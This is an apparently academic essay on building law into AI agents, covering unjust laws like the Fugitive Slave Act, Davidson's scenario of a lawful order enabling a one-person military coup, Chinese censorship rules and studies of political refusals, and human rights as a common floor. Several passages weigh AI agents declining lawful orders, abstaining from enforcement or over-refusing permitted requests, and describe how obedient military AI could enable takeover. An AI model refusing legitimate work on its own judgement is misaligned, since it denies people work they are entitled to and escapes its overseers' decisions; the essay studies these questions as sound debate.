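Full obedience makes an agent predictable, gives the developer no veto over legislation, and leaves the blame for a bad law with the people who passed it. The danger is that it also removes the human reluctance that victims of bad laws often depend on. In 1851, a crowd rescued Shadrach Minkins, who had been arrested under the Fugitive Slave Act, from a Boston courtroom, and juries would not convict the people accused of helping. Three years later, the government needed troops to get another fugitive, Anthony Burns, from the courthouse to a ship. Obedient agents would have made it easier for the government to enforce the Act and overcome this kind of resistance.

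Radbruch described Kleine, an executioner's assistant who showed no reluctance. He took part in 931 executions between April 1944 and March 1945 and earned 26,433 marks for them. After the war a court sentenced him to death, and a newspaper report stressed that he could have given up the job at any time, which an agent that obeys all valid law cannot do.

An agent that disobeys extremely unjust laws avoids this, but it needs a threshold, and Radbruch thought it impossible to draw a sharper line than "intolerable". The case looks easy now because we know the answer, but a developer in Charleston in 1850 would probably have trained an agent to regard the rescue of a fugitive slave as the intolerable injustice. Today, some people think it intolerable for a state to ban abortion, and others think it intolerable for a state to allow it. If a developer decides which of them is right, the agent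 again follows its developer's values, on the questions where those values are most controversial.

If an AI system may disobey the law to prevent a great evil, users would also learn to argue that this threshold has been met, and some would have a reason to invent the evil. In the first version of Davidson's coup scenario, for example, General Rennick tells his AI system that foreign intelligence has compromised the civilian government.

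If some AI systems refuse to enforce an unjust law while others enforce it, the law also no longer applies equally. Kolt and colleagues ask what an AI system should do about a tax that mainly harms a minority with little political power. Suppose a city taxes street stalls 600 a year, and almost all the stallholders are immigrants who cannot vote. The eastern district's tax office uses one company's agent, which collects the tax. The western district's office uses another company's agent, which rejects the tax as intolerable and does not collect it. The tax was already unjust, but it had treated stallholders in both districts alike. Now two people who sell the same dumplings pay different amounts because their tax offices chose different agents.

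Kolt and colleagues warn that this kind of choice could eventually erode the rule of law, though they note that prosecutors and judges already exercise discretion. The comparison is only partly fair, because voters or superiors can replace a prosecutor, while the users of a popular model might not notice that it had made a choice.

A developer can reduce these risks by publishing a short list of wrongs in advance, such as slavery, genocide and racial persecution, instead of asking the agent to judge whether each law is just. International human rights law is one possible source for the list. The stall tax would not be on it, so the agent would collect the tax and leave the injustice for the political process to address. This is hard on the stallholders, but letting a software company decide which taxes a city may collect would be no easier to justify.

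Abstaining has a good historical precedent. In 1842 the Supreme Court indicated that the states did not have to help recover people who had escaped slavery. The next year Massachusetts forbade its officials to arrest them and barred the use of its jails to hold them. The state did not hide anyone or fight the slave catchers. But the precedent also shows that abstention may achieve little, because Congress responded in 1850 by giving the work to federal commissioners and marshals.

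Abstention isn't neutral either. Refusing to help the marshal or the fugitive would have hurt the fugitive more, because the marshal had money, deputies and a jail, while the fugitive had only his friends. The agent would also need a threshold for abstaining, since it would do very little work if it abstained whenever somebody thought the law involved was unjust.

Abstention limits the harm a mistake can do. If the agent wrongly refuses to collect a fair tax, a clerk can still collect it, but if it wrongly decides that a law is void and starts hiding people from the police, the damage may be hard to undo. So abstention, limited to a short public list, seems the best of the three options for an agent whose moral judgement people don't yet have much reason to trust. It works only while there are still people who can do the job, because if every clerk and marshal were an AI agent, declining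 to enforce a law would amount to repealing it.

### Lies that nobody can prosecute

Law can also fail people by permitting wrongs. In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board who had never served in the military, told a public meeting that he was a retired marine and had received the Medal of Honor. Prosecutors charged him under a federal statute against false claims to military medals, but the Supreme Court struck down the statute in 2012. Several justices feared that if the government could punish this lie, it could draw up a list of subjects on which lying was a crime.

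Most lies are legal. The law punishes lies that take someone's money, ruin a reputation or mislead a court, but it generally doesn't punish a husband for hiding an affair or a friend for praising a novel she hasn't read. Most cruelty is legal too. A father can tell his son every day that he is a disappointment to the family, and no court will stop him unless this amounts to abuse.

Liberal legal systems deliberately leave these wrongs unpunished. To punish them, the state would have to investigate people in their homes, and officials would have to choose which of millions of liars to prosecute. People also disagree about when kindness justifies a lie. Patrick Devlin, a British judge, thought society could use criminal law to protect its shared morality. Hart replied in the 1960s that people's disgust at what others do is not enough to justify punishing them.

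These are reasons not to send people to prison, not reasons for an AI system to help them. Alvarez's right to lie without going to jail didn't entitle him to help writing the lie. An agent can decline to write the speech without spying on anyone or giving an official any new power. So it would be a mistake for a developer to assume that society approves of whatever the law permits. This mistake is especially easy to make with a system that learns its values from law, because statutes contain very little evidence that people mind being lied to by their friends.

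### What goes above the lower bound

If law deliberately leaves so much unregulated, it can only be a lower bound, as Kolt and colleagues take it to be, and other norms have to govern the rest. This creates a problem for the argument from legitimacy.

A landlord might ask an AI agent to write to a recently widowed tenant who is two weeks behind with her rent, and to make the letter as frightening as the law allows. A law-following agent will not threaten her with arrest, but it could mention eviction in every paragraph and time the letter to arrive on the day of the funeral. If the landlord's wishes decide whatever the law leaves open, the agent will help him with any cruelty that is legal. If the developer's values decide, the company that people distrusted over Gemini's pictures controls how harshly a landlord may write to his tenants. Defenders of the argument turned to law because they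 found both user control and developer control unsatisfactory.

Defenders of building law into AI can reply that the decisions left once law has dealt with fraud and violence each matter less, but there are far more of them. Most of what people ask a chatbot to do raises no legal question, so a developer who builds in the whole of the criminal law still shapes most of its users' conversations through choices the law doesn't settle.

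New legislation could address some of the wrongs that the law now permits. A parliament could, for example, require AI agents to be honest about matters on which people may legally lie. But Kolt and colleagues note that free speech protections, including the First Amendment in the United States, may prevent legislatures from imposing some restrictions on AI systems. Where legislatures cannot act, private bodies will have to supply the norms, even if voters would prefer to choose them.

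Some developer values are easier to defend than others. An agent that refuses to time the landlord's letter to coincide with a funeral barely inconveniences him, because he can post it himself, and almost nobody thinks he ought to send it then. Kolt and colleagues also mention more ambitious goals, such as supporting users' long-term health and well-being. An agent with that goal has to decide whether a man who works eighty hours a week is ruining his life or enjoying it. The developer has much less standing to settle that question, because people disagree about what a good life is and the man himself has the best claim to decide.

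### A lawful order to build one terminal

Some wrongs are legal only because nobody could commit them when legislators wrote the law. Davidson imagines a future American military whose autonomous units carry out orders without question. Thousands of officers each command a different part, so directing the whole force still requires many people to cooperate. An AI system then receives an order to connect everything to a single terminal, which would let whoever held it, lawfully or by theft, direct the entire military. The order is authentic and fully lawful, and the system has no evidence that anyone means harm.

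If the system obeys, it may enable a single person to carry out a coup. If it refuses, it disobeys a lawful order because of its own view of how a country should organise its army. Davidson attributes the problem to laws written without such capabilities in mind.

Besides refusing illegal orders, human soldiers can question an order that makes no sense or delay carrying out a reckless one. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, argues that replacing them with perfectly loyal machines removes this protection layer by layer. The danger grows well before every human is replaced, because each replacement means a plotter has to win over fewer people.

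Needing many people's cooperation can make a coup much less likely to succeed. If a coup needs twenty commanders, and each has an even chance of joining, the chance that all twenty join is about one in a million. If it needs only the person at the terminal, the chance is one in two. Officers influence one another, so the first figure is too low, but the difference would still be large.

Legislators who write rules for human beings rely, often without noticing, on the fact that people get tired, cost money and sometimes refuse. They never had to forbid one person to operate the whole army, because no one could. A town may have a duty to answer every request for public records, which is manageable when residents send a few each week, but an AI agent could lawfully send 50,000 in a night.

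Law-following design would still help in Davidson's case. He assumes that the units obey without question, and that obedience is part of the danger. If each unit checked the legality of its orders, the units would refuse many orders from a thief at the terminal. But they could not refuse the order to build the terminal, because that order is legal, and they might still obey an illegal order that came with convincing paperwork.

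An agent could also look beyond the letter of the law and reason that a constitution that divides power so carefully cannot allow this. A court might agree, but none has considered the question, and an agent that found a new constitutional prohibition on its own would be making law for the army.

Abstention works better here than in the fugitive's case. In peacetime, nobody suffers much if the terminal takes another year. The system could decline to build it, tell its commanders why, and leave the work to human engineers, some of whom might object or tell Congress. In wartime the delay could be harmful, and someone would have to decide beforehand how much risk to accept.

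It would be better for the legislature to act first. Torges looks to the safeguards that nuclear states developed for a similar problem, which include authenticating orders cryptographically, limiting how much of the force one compromised point can control, and requiring more than one person to approve a launch. Torges expects commanders to welcome measures that keep outsiders from taking control but to resist those that constrain the commanders themselves. A statute could impose both kinds of measures, and a law-following agent would then have a legal reason to refuse the terminal.

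### Which conclusions survive

Law alone is not enough, because an agent that followed every valid law could still have found the man in Boston, written the landlord's letter and built the terminal.

A requirement to build all valid law into AI systems also fails, because under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 it would have compelled developers to help slave catchers. A narrower requirement can be defended if it covers prohibitions on serious wrongs, such as fraud and violence, and makes exceptions for extreme injustice, with the exceptions open to inspection in advance. It would have to be justified partly by the harm those wrongs do, since the Fugitive Slave Act was enacted through much the same democratic process as other statutes of its time.

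There is still a presumption that law is preferable to a developer's own values. A developer who dislikes a gambling law or a tax should normally build it in anyway, because living with other people means accepting lost votes on such matters. The presumption no longer holds when the law requires help with something like slavery, and it offers no guidance on matters the law doesn't address.

Even the weakest claim, that a developer who builds the law into an AI system wrongs nobody, needs an exception. A company that supplied the marshal's agent would have wronged the man the agent found, regardless of what Congress had voted for.

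## Whether rival states may build in their own law

Suppose an elected parliament passes a statute requiring every AI agent sold in its country to follow the country's law. The one-party state next door copies the statute word for word. That state's law forbids organising a petition without a permit, which officials never grant. When a nurse there asks her AI agent to help collect signatures for a night bus to the hospital, the agent refuses and correctly tells her that the petition would be illegal.

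A critic can draw three separate objections from cases like this:

- Parity: if legitimacy licenses one state to build in its law, every state can claim the same licence, including the nurse's.
- Competition: a state that makes its AI systems obey the law may lose, in trade or in war, to a state that does not.
- Export: a model carries the law of its home country to people abroad who never had a say in it.

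The parity objection challenges the argument from legitimacy most directly, because it suggests that the argument would justify too much. The competition objection concerns the disadvantages of building in law, and the export objection concerns the people affected by it.

### Valid, democratic or just

The strength of the parity objection depends on what a state must show before it may build its law into AI systems. It might only have to show that the law is valid, or it might also have to show that the law is democratic or just.

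If validity is enough, the nurse's government qualifies, and so does that of a general who seized power last week, provided that judges apply his decrees. Requiring only validity has some appeal because international law treats states as sovereign equals whatever their form of government, and because a developer with customers in 150 countries could follow the local law in each without judging its constitution. But it removes legitimacy from the argument and leaves only practical advantages such as clarity, which a dictatorship's law can also have.

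Kolt and colleagues claim legitimacy for legal rules only "in democratic societies governed by the rule of law". This excludes one-party states, but it means that the justification rests mostly on democracy. Because democracy comes in degrees, someone has to decide how democratic a state must be for its law to qualify.

The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg publishes the most detailed data for this purpose. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) sorts countries into four types as of the end of 2025. Liberal democracies combine free and fair elections with courts and legislatures that restrain the executive. Electoral democracies also hold free and fair elections, but their restraints on the executive are weaker. Electoral autocracies hold multiparty elections that are not free and fair, and closed autocracies hold no multiparty elections for their top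 offices.

| Lowest type that passes | States that pass | Share of world population | United States | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | 31 | 7% | No | No | No |
| Electoral democracy | 87 | 26% | Yes | No | No |
| Electoral autocracy | 144 | 72% | Yes | Yes | No |

In 2025, the United States was no longer classed as a liberal democracy, for the first time in over fifty years. If only liberal democracies may build in their own law, neither the United States nor China qualifies, although their companies make most of the leading models. A threshold of electoral democracy would still exclude the states where about three-quarters of the world's people live. Twenty-one countries, including Mexico, Kenya and Indonesia, are so close to that threshold that Nord and colleagues think the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

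The choice of threshold depends on why democracy matters. If law binds people because they had an equal say, as Waldron holds, elections matter most, and V-Dem finds American elections largely unaffected so far. O'Keefe and colleagues rely more on judicial review and on the number of elected bodies that must approve a law. V-Dem classes such restraints as liberal rather than electoral. Its score for how far Congress constrains the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest point in over a century. By O'Keefe and colleagues' own standards, American law has less legitimacy than it had a few years ago.

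Although an autocracy fails the threshold, much of its law deserves compliance for other reasons. An agent should not forge a safety certificate in Hanoi, because somebody could die, and it should keep to the side of the road that everyone else uses. But an autocracy lacks the standing to settle questions on which its people reasonably disagree, such as whether anyone may organise a petition. The ban may still matter to the nurse's agent as a fact, so even an agent willing to help her should warn her that the police might arrest her.

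Requiring law to be just would address the petition ban more directly, but somebody would have to decide which laws are just. Defenders turned to law largely to keep developers from making that decision for everyone, and governments cannot make it either, since each would approve its own statutes. Radbruch's formula requires less judgement because it excludes only intolerable injustice, but it might well allow a ban on unlicensed petitions. A test strict enough to exclude the ban would also exclude many ordinary laws that a parliament passed fairly but some citizens think unjust. The most defensible condition is probably that the law be democratic and not require help with any of a short list of extreme wrongs. This requires some moral judgement, but far less than a general test of justice.

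### Whether a false claim weakens a true one

With a democratic condition in place, a defender can reply to the parity objection that a false claim to legitimacy does not undermine a true one. Quacks who call themselves doctors don't take away real doctors' right to prescribe. Even if the nurse's government copies the wording of the parliament's statute, its law lacks the backing of elections.

This reply is logically sound. In practice, though, a medical board can stop a quack from practising, but no comparable body can stop a government. Each government judges its own legitimacy, and most claim to be legitimate, including closed autocracies such as North Korea, which officially calls itself a Democratic People's Republic.

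A critic might instead predict that if democracies make law-following agents normal, they will develop the methods autocracies need and give autocracies an excuse to use them. The critic would be right about the methods, because a technique that reliably makes agents obey a fraud statute should work just as well for a ban on petitions. The claim about an excuse is weaker, because the Chinese government evidently did not need one. Its political rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, before any democracy required AI models to follow the law in general.

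Defenders can also say that a state's licence covers only its own subjects. Legitimacy holds between an institution and particular people, so a parliament's standing to build in its law extends only to those who live under it. This prevents either neighbour from claiming authority over the other's residents. But it does not protect the nurse, who is her government's subject. On its own, the limit would help her government, which could say that what its agents refuse to do at home is no concern of outsiders. So defenders still need the democratic condition, under which her government has no licence at all.

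### Rawls and Buchanan on undemocratic states

The democratic condition may be too strict. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls argued that liberal societies should accept some undemocratic societies as equals. He imagined a country, Kazanistan, where only Muslims can hold the highest offices but others can practise their religions without fear. Its people have no equal vote, but they belong to groups that the government must consult, and officials must listen to dissent and answer it conscientiously. Kazanistan does not attack its neighbours and respects basic human rights. Rawls called such societies "decent" and held that their laws impose genuine moral duties on everyone in their territory.

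If he is right, law can have moral standing without being made democratically, and the third premise is too narrow. Kazanistan would then have about as much right to close shops during Friday prayers, and to build that rule into the AI agents that run them, as a parliament has to close shops on Sundays.

Rawls's theory gives the nurse's government much less. A state that never permits a petition can hardly claim to consult people, and a state that imprisons someone for advocating an end to one-party rule, as China did with the writer Liu Xiaobo, is not answering dissent conscientiously. But Rawls's list of human rights is short. He thought that Articles 3 to 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights could count as human rights proper, subject to some questions of interpretation. That leaves out the next three articles, which cover freedom of expression, freedom of assembly and the right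 to take part in government. A decent society could therefore build fairly extensive limits on speech into its AI systems, as long as people could still complain to officials and get an answer.

Allen Buchanan sets a higher standard in his work on when states should recognise one another. Recognition acknowledges that a government controls some territory, and it also gives that government powers, such as making treaties and claiming protection from interference. Buchanan argues that states which give these powers to an oppressor become accomplices in how it uses them. In his view, a new state deserves recognition only if it meets minimal standards of justice at home and abroad and did not arise by usurping a legitimate state. He also argues that where a society has the institutions to authorise its rulers democratically, only a democratic government can be legitimate.

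His point about accomplices applies to developers too. A company that builds a petition ban into its agents gives the regime a new power to stop the nurse before she collects a single signature, without sending police. The company therefore needs a better justification than the validity of the ban. The comparison is imperfect because a company that refuses may lose the market to a local firm that will build in the ban. Its refusal would then help the nurse less, but that doesn't justify taking part.

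Rawls and Buchanan disagree mainly about whether people can owe obedience to a government that consults them but that they cannot remove. Rawls's answer seems tolerable for rules about shop hours, but Buchanan's is more convincing for rules about criticism and petitions, partly for a reason Rawls could accept. Officials can answer dissent only if it reaches them, and if every AI agent in the country refuses to help with complaints, the consultation will look more harmonious than it is.

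### What China requires of its models

China is the clearest example of a state that builds contested political rules into AI models. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the main regulation, the Interim Measures of 2023. It requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. Companies whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that 611 services had registered by November 2025.

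China's regulator published draft rules for public comment in April 2023 and softened parts of them before the final version. Kolt and colleagues cite public comment as one of the procedures in favour of democratic law, so China's rules share at least one feature with democratic law. But the Chinese public could not remove the officials who chose which comments to accept.

A national standard quantifies these requirements. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025, lists 31 kinds of risk. Many would be familiar to a lawyer in any democracy, including defamation, copyright infringement, age discrimination and the disclosure of trade secrets. The political prohibitions from the Interim Measures come first.

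To check how a model handles these risks, an assessor asks it a sample of at least 300 questions that it should refuse and another of at least 300 that it should answer. The model passes if it refuses at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second. The second sample must include questions about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by training its model to avoid politics. Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the standard. CSET, the American research centre that published the English translation, doubts that the stricter parts are enforceable, because Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

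A legislature that wanted agents to obey fraud law would benefit from copying some of this, especially the limit on needless refusals. But how well the rules are tested does not affect whether they are legitimate.

### What the models refuse

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, while the five American models refused at most 2.8% of the time. Some of the Chinese models' answers were false. One described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. The gap between the two groups was much smaller on less sensitive topics, so general differences in quality or caution can't fully explain it.

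The Chinese model that refused least, ChatGLM, was also the only one from before the Interim Measures took effect. This fits the theory that regulation causes the refusals, but it is a single model, and Pan and Xu say their study doesn't establish a cause. Most of the models in their study date from 2023.

A more recent experiment isolates the political element better. For *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They changed only the names of the cities and the government, so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. The percentages below are rates of outright refusal in English.

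| Developers | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86% | 24% | 29% |
| Four American models | 23% | 0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese model Kimi gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but it declined the matching request about Chinese cities and directed the user to official channels. A merely cautious model would have treated the two requests alike. The American models also refused more often when the request concerned China, though the effect was much smaller. This suggests that something besides Chinese regulation contributes to the pattern.

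When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, the gap between Chinese and foreign settings shrank from about 62 percentage points to about 20, partly because the models more often avoided helping without openly refusing. Such answers made up 23% of political responses in Chinese and 2% in English. A nurse who received one might not realise that the model had declined to help her.

The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to express opinions. Across all three settings, they refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of the government, but only 24% of requests to express support without organising anyone. Earlier research found the same pattern in Chinese censorship of social media, where censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that could lead people to organise.

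However, the models also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anybody. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify such requests instead of fulfilling them, the three models that always cooperated correctly labelled 95% as harmless in this respect. The models may refuse these requests because a company risks a penalty if its model answers too much and risks less if it answers too little.

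This complicates the idea that China is building in its law. China's constitution gives citizens the right to criticise state bodies, and the experiment's requests were for lawful activity. If developers are refusing more than the rules require, some refusals come from the developers' own caution, which has no claim to legitimacy even if every valid law has one.

Evidence about other states is thinner. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two Russian systems, GigaChat and YandexGPT, very often refused to answer questions in Russian about political figures. But the study counted some answers as refusals just because they mentioned a lack of knowledge about the person, so not every recorded refusal is a sign of censorship.

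### An American order about neutrality

The American federal government has addressed the political content of models through its own purchasing. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order refers to Gemini's pictures of Vikings and the Pope without naming Gemini. It says developers must not favour ideological dogmas, and the only example it names is "diversity, equity, and inclusion". A developer may still build in an ideological judgement if the user asks for it or can easily see it, and may satisfy the neutrality rule by disclosing documents such as the system prompt.

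The order remains in effect, and agencies are still carrying it out. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget gave them instructions in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). According to Government Executive (2025), the instructions were to modify existing contracts as well as new ones. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of much of the government, then drafted standard contract terms for AI. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected, and that some of the objections were to the "unbiased AI principles". The GSA issued its final terms on 1 October 2026. Later that month, Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported that the Defense Department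 had issued its own guidance to support the order.

This is less restrictive than the Chinese system. A Chinese company that fails its assessment cannot launch a public service, while an American company that loses a federal contract can still sell its model to everyone else. The order itself includes a warning against regulating what private customers can buy. Governments also have good reason to care about their own tools, since a citizen who writes to the tax office should not get a partisan reply.

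Still, the order is a poor example of the law that defenders of building law into AI admire. Congress never voted on it, and the next president could replace it with an order that targets the opposite dogma. Its neutrality rule is also not obviously neutral, because its only example of dogma comes from the politics of the president's opponents. The order may also affect people outside the government, because a developer that finds it too expensive to maintain a separate model for federal customers may change the model that everyone uses.

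### Losing to an unbound rival

A highly legitimate legislature might still hesitate to bind its country's AI agents to its laws if rival states leave theirs unbound. The United States faced a similar problem after it forbade its companies to bribe foreign officials in 1977. American firms complained for two decades that they were losing contracts to competitors from countries such as Germany, where companies could deduct foreign bribes from their taxes. In 1997 most rich countries signed a convention against bribing foreign officials. But the pressure continued, and in February 2025 President Trump paused enforcement of the American law, arguing that it put American companies at a disadvantage. The Justice Department resumed enforcement that June under narrower guidelines.

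Whether a state should bind its AI agents to its own law, even if its rival does not, depends partly on what it gains at home. Suppose that if only one of two rivals binds its agents, that state loses 2 points and the other gains 2, and that if both make the same choice, neither gains an advantage. Binding also benefits each state at home, because its officials can no longer use agents to break the law against its citizens.

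If this benefit is worth 3 points, a state should bind its agents whatever its rival does. It will get 3 points instead of 2 if the rival's agents are bound, and 1 instead of 0 if they are not. If the benefit is worth only 1 point, each state does better to leave its agents unbound, whatever the other does. Both then get 0, although each would have got 1 if they had signed a treaty to bind their agents and kept to it.

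A state probably benefits a lot at home from building its law into agents that work inside government, since protection against a coup is worth a good deal even if a rival's army can act slightly faster. The domestic benefit is smaller for agents that bid on contracts abroad, and an international agreement matters more for them.

The competition objection also tends to exaggerate what a state gives up by having its AI agents follow its own law. Legislatures often authorise their intelligence services to break into foreign computers, and a law-following agent could do that work. If a rule puts the state at too great a disadvantage, the legislature can amend it. The main advantage left to a rival that doesn't bind its agents to its law is that they will break that law, which is also a danger to the rival's government.

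International law is harder to fit into this reply, because no parliament can amend it alone. Davidson includes lawful domestic orders that conflict with international law among the hard cases for AI systems. A state whose agents refuse such orders could be at a real disadvantage against one whose agents obey them. But even there, the objection shows only that obeying the law weakens a state's position, and a legislature doesn't lose its standing because rival states behave worse.

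### Law that travels with the model

A government's censorship rules used to stop more or less at its border, since it could give orders only to companies within its reach. Liu and colleagues point out that with AI models, how far the rules spread depends on where the developer puts the restriction. A filter that runs alongside the model affects only the developer's own service, but a restriction trained into the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, is present in every copy of the model.

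The experiments can't distinguish between these two possibilities, but they also included two smaller models that anyone can download, one American and one Chinese. Together, these models refused 37% of requests set in China and 22% of requests set elsewhere, so at least part of the pattern seems able to spread with downloaded models.

Suppose a university in Nairobi downloads a Chinese model for its students. One of them asks for help with a petition to improve her grandparents' local clinic in Shanghai, and the model refuses. The Chinese government has no authority over a student in Kenya, and nobody told her that the model came with that government's rules. The government may not have meant to reach her, since the Interim Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. But the national standard calls for test questions in every language a service supports, and a company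 that trains one model for all its customers will give them all the same restrictions.

*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of this bias in every model it tested. It warned that the bias would extend information controls that had mainly harmed people inside China to Chinese communities abroad. A government can influence foreign models even without a legal rule. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) found that commercial models answered more favourably about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and linked this to state-controlled media. No account of legitimate law could justify that influence, because it involves no law that anyone could obey or contest.

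Democracies export their law too. If an American company trains its model to treat copyright as an American court would, the model applies to users in Brazil the decisions of a Congress they cannot vote for. Most Brazilians will mind this less than the student minds the refusal of her petition, but theories that base authority on an equal say in making the law don't support either case.

A developer can reduce the problem by keeping local law out of the weights and supplying it through a database or the system prompt, so that a university in Nairobi would get Kenyan rules. But whoever runs the model can delete those rules. This may be acceptable for copyright or shop hours. For fraud and murder, a developer has good reason to train the prohibition into the weights, where a criminal can't easily remove it. Nearly every country forbids both, so hardly anyone abroad could complain of living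 under foreign law. This suggests training models on norms that almost all countries share and supplying the rest locally, though somebody has to identify the shared norms.

### Human rights as a common floor

Kolt and colleagues cite three attempts to bring international law into the design of AI systems. Prabhakaran and co-authors argued in 2022 that AI researchers tend to assume that people agree on the values they give their models, and that human rights are a better starting point because people in many cultures already recognise them. They also thought that starting from rights would make researchers ask who gets hurt, and how, instead of focusing on the machine's flaws.

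In 2023, Bajgar and Horenovsky proposed negative rights as a more precise starting point. These are rights not to have certain things done to you, such as the right not to be killed or tortured. An agent can respect them just by not doing those things, which makes them easier to turn into technical constraints and perhaps easier for governments to agree on.

Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) considered treaties more generally. States would agree on a treaty and use AI agents that refuse orders that would violate it. This could also ease the problem of competition, provided each state could check which agents the others were really using.

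The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 by 48 votes to none. Eight states abstained, including the Soviet Union, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. But most of Africa and much of Asia were still under colonial rule, so Kenyans, for example, had no government of their own to cast a vote.

A deeper problem is that treaties get their legal force from the consent of states. When a dictator signs one, he consents on behalf of people who never chose him, and if his signature is enough to give a norm authority, every valid law again becomes a candidate for building into AI systems. Defenders of human rights usually reply that rights protect people from governments and so don't depend on what governments have signed. That is a good reply, but it justifies the ban on torture by the wrongness of torture, not by how the law was made. The treaties then serve mainly as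 evidence that people in very different societies accept the ban.

Human rights law is also vague where states disagree. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, protects freedom of expression but allows legal restrictions that are necessary for national security, public order, health or morals. The nurse's government will say that its petition ban protects public order. The UN committee that monitors the covenant would probably disagree, but it cannot enforce its opinion. An agent would have to accept the government's reading or rely on its own, much as it would with the general's memorandum. Many rights are also addressed to states, so it is unclear what they require of anyone else, and a paving firm's agent would get very little guidance from a right such as the right to a fair trial.

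Finally, states have accepted different treaties, as the United States and China illustrate.

| Treaty | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Genocide (1948) | Ratified | Ratified |
| Racial discrimination (1965) | Ratified | Joined |
| Civil and political rights (1966) | Ratified, with reservations | Signed only |
| Economic, social and cultural rights (1966) | Signed only | Ratified |
| Torture (1984) | Ratified | Ratified |
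| Rights of the child (1989) | Signed only | Ratified |

If the floor includes only what both countries have accepted, it covers genocide, racial discrimination and torture. It should also cover slavery, because international lawyers regard the bans on slavery, genocide and torture as binding on every state, even those that have not agreed to them. The resulting floor is close to the short list of extreme wrongs that a democracy's own agents should refuse to assist, so a developer could reasonably train it into every copy of a model.

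Such a floor would have kept the marshal's agent from hunting down the man in Boston. But it does little to answer the parity objection, because it leaves out the rights that divide democracies from autocracies, such as criticising the government and organising with other people. In the nurse's country, an agent that followed the floor and otherwise obeyed local law would refuse to help the police torture her, but it would also refuse to help her collect signatures for the bus.

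## Law compared with other sources of norms in a divided society

Suppose a sixteen-year-old tells her school's AI tutor that she has stopped believing in her parents' religion, and asks whether she should tell them. A ban on torture and genocide doesn't help the tutor answer, and few countries have a statute that would. Her parents, teachers and friends might all give her different advice, even if they had all thought carefully and wished her well.

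Rawls called lasting disagreement of this kind reasonable pluralism. He thought it was the normal result of people reasoning freely, not a sign that some of them are selfish or stupid. The evidence on moral questions is hard to assess, people give the same considerations different weight, and their experiences differ. A woman who left a strict church at sixteen and a man whose faith got him through a divorce may never agree about what the girl should do.

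Rawls concluded that a whole society could share one religion or moral philosophy only if the state forced it to, and he included secular theories such as utilitarianism. An AI company can't imprison people for their beliefs, but if its AI tutor gave every doubting teenager in the country utilitarian advice, parents who reject utilitarianism would have good reason to complain.

### Agreement for different reasons

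Rawls hoped that citizens who disagree about religion and morality could still agree on basic political principles, each for reasons drawn from their own beliefs. He called this an overlapping consensus. A Catholic might support religious freedom because she thinks faith is worthless unless it is voluntary, and an atheist because he doesn't trust the state to judge religious claims.

An overlapping consensus is more stable than a truce. Many Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe tolerated each other only because neither side could win, and would have stopped as soon as one side could. A Catholic and an atheist who both think religious freedom is right would go on supporting it even if one of them gained power over the other.

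The philosopher Iason Gabriel applied this idea to AI in 2020. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) summarises his view that developers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs widely regard as fair, rather than try to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. On this view, the process for choosing the principles should not give anyone an arbitrary advantage.

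Gabriel considered three ways to find such principles. The first was to look for an existing overlapping consensus, with human rights as the obvious candidate. The second was to ask what people would choose if they did not know their own position in society. Someone who might turn out to be the girl, her father or her pastor would probably want the tutor to keep her secret unless she was in danger, though a person who expected to care most about her soul might not. The third was to combine people's actual views by a fair method.

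Law is not a separate method on this list, but its defenders can present it as an established version of the third. The survey by Kolt and colleagues, including Gabriel, similarly argues that people who disagree about whether an action is right can often still use a formal process to find out whether it is lawful.

The third premise requires law to have more standing than any available alternative. The main alternatives are a moral theory, a developer's specification, principles collected from the public, and systems that vary with the user or community. The table compares them with law on four questions.

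| Source of norms | Who had a say | Can losers reopen the matter? | How much conduct does it cover? | Can minorities live with it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic law | Voters, through representatives | Yes, in elections and sometimes in court | Little of everyday life | Usually, if rights protect them |
| A moral theory | Whoever chose the theory | Only by persuading whoever chose it | Almost everything | Only if they accept the theory |
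| A developer's specification | Mostly the company's staff | By complaining or leaving | Almost everything | If the company is considerate |
| Public input | A sample of the public | If the organiser asks again | Whatever the organiser asks about | Better if the method requires broad support |
| Varied systems | Each user or community | Yes, by changing the settings | Mainly private choices | Yes, except for dissenters within a community |

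### Law, ethics and poetry

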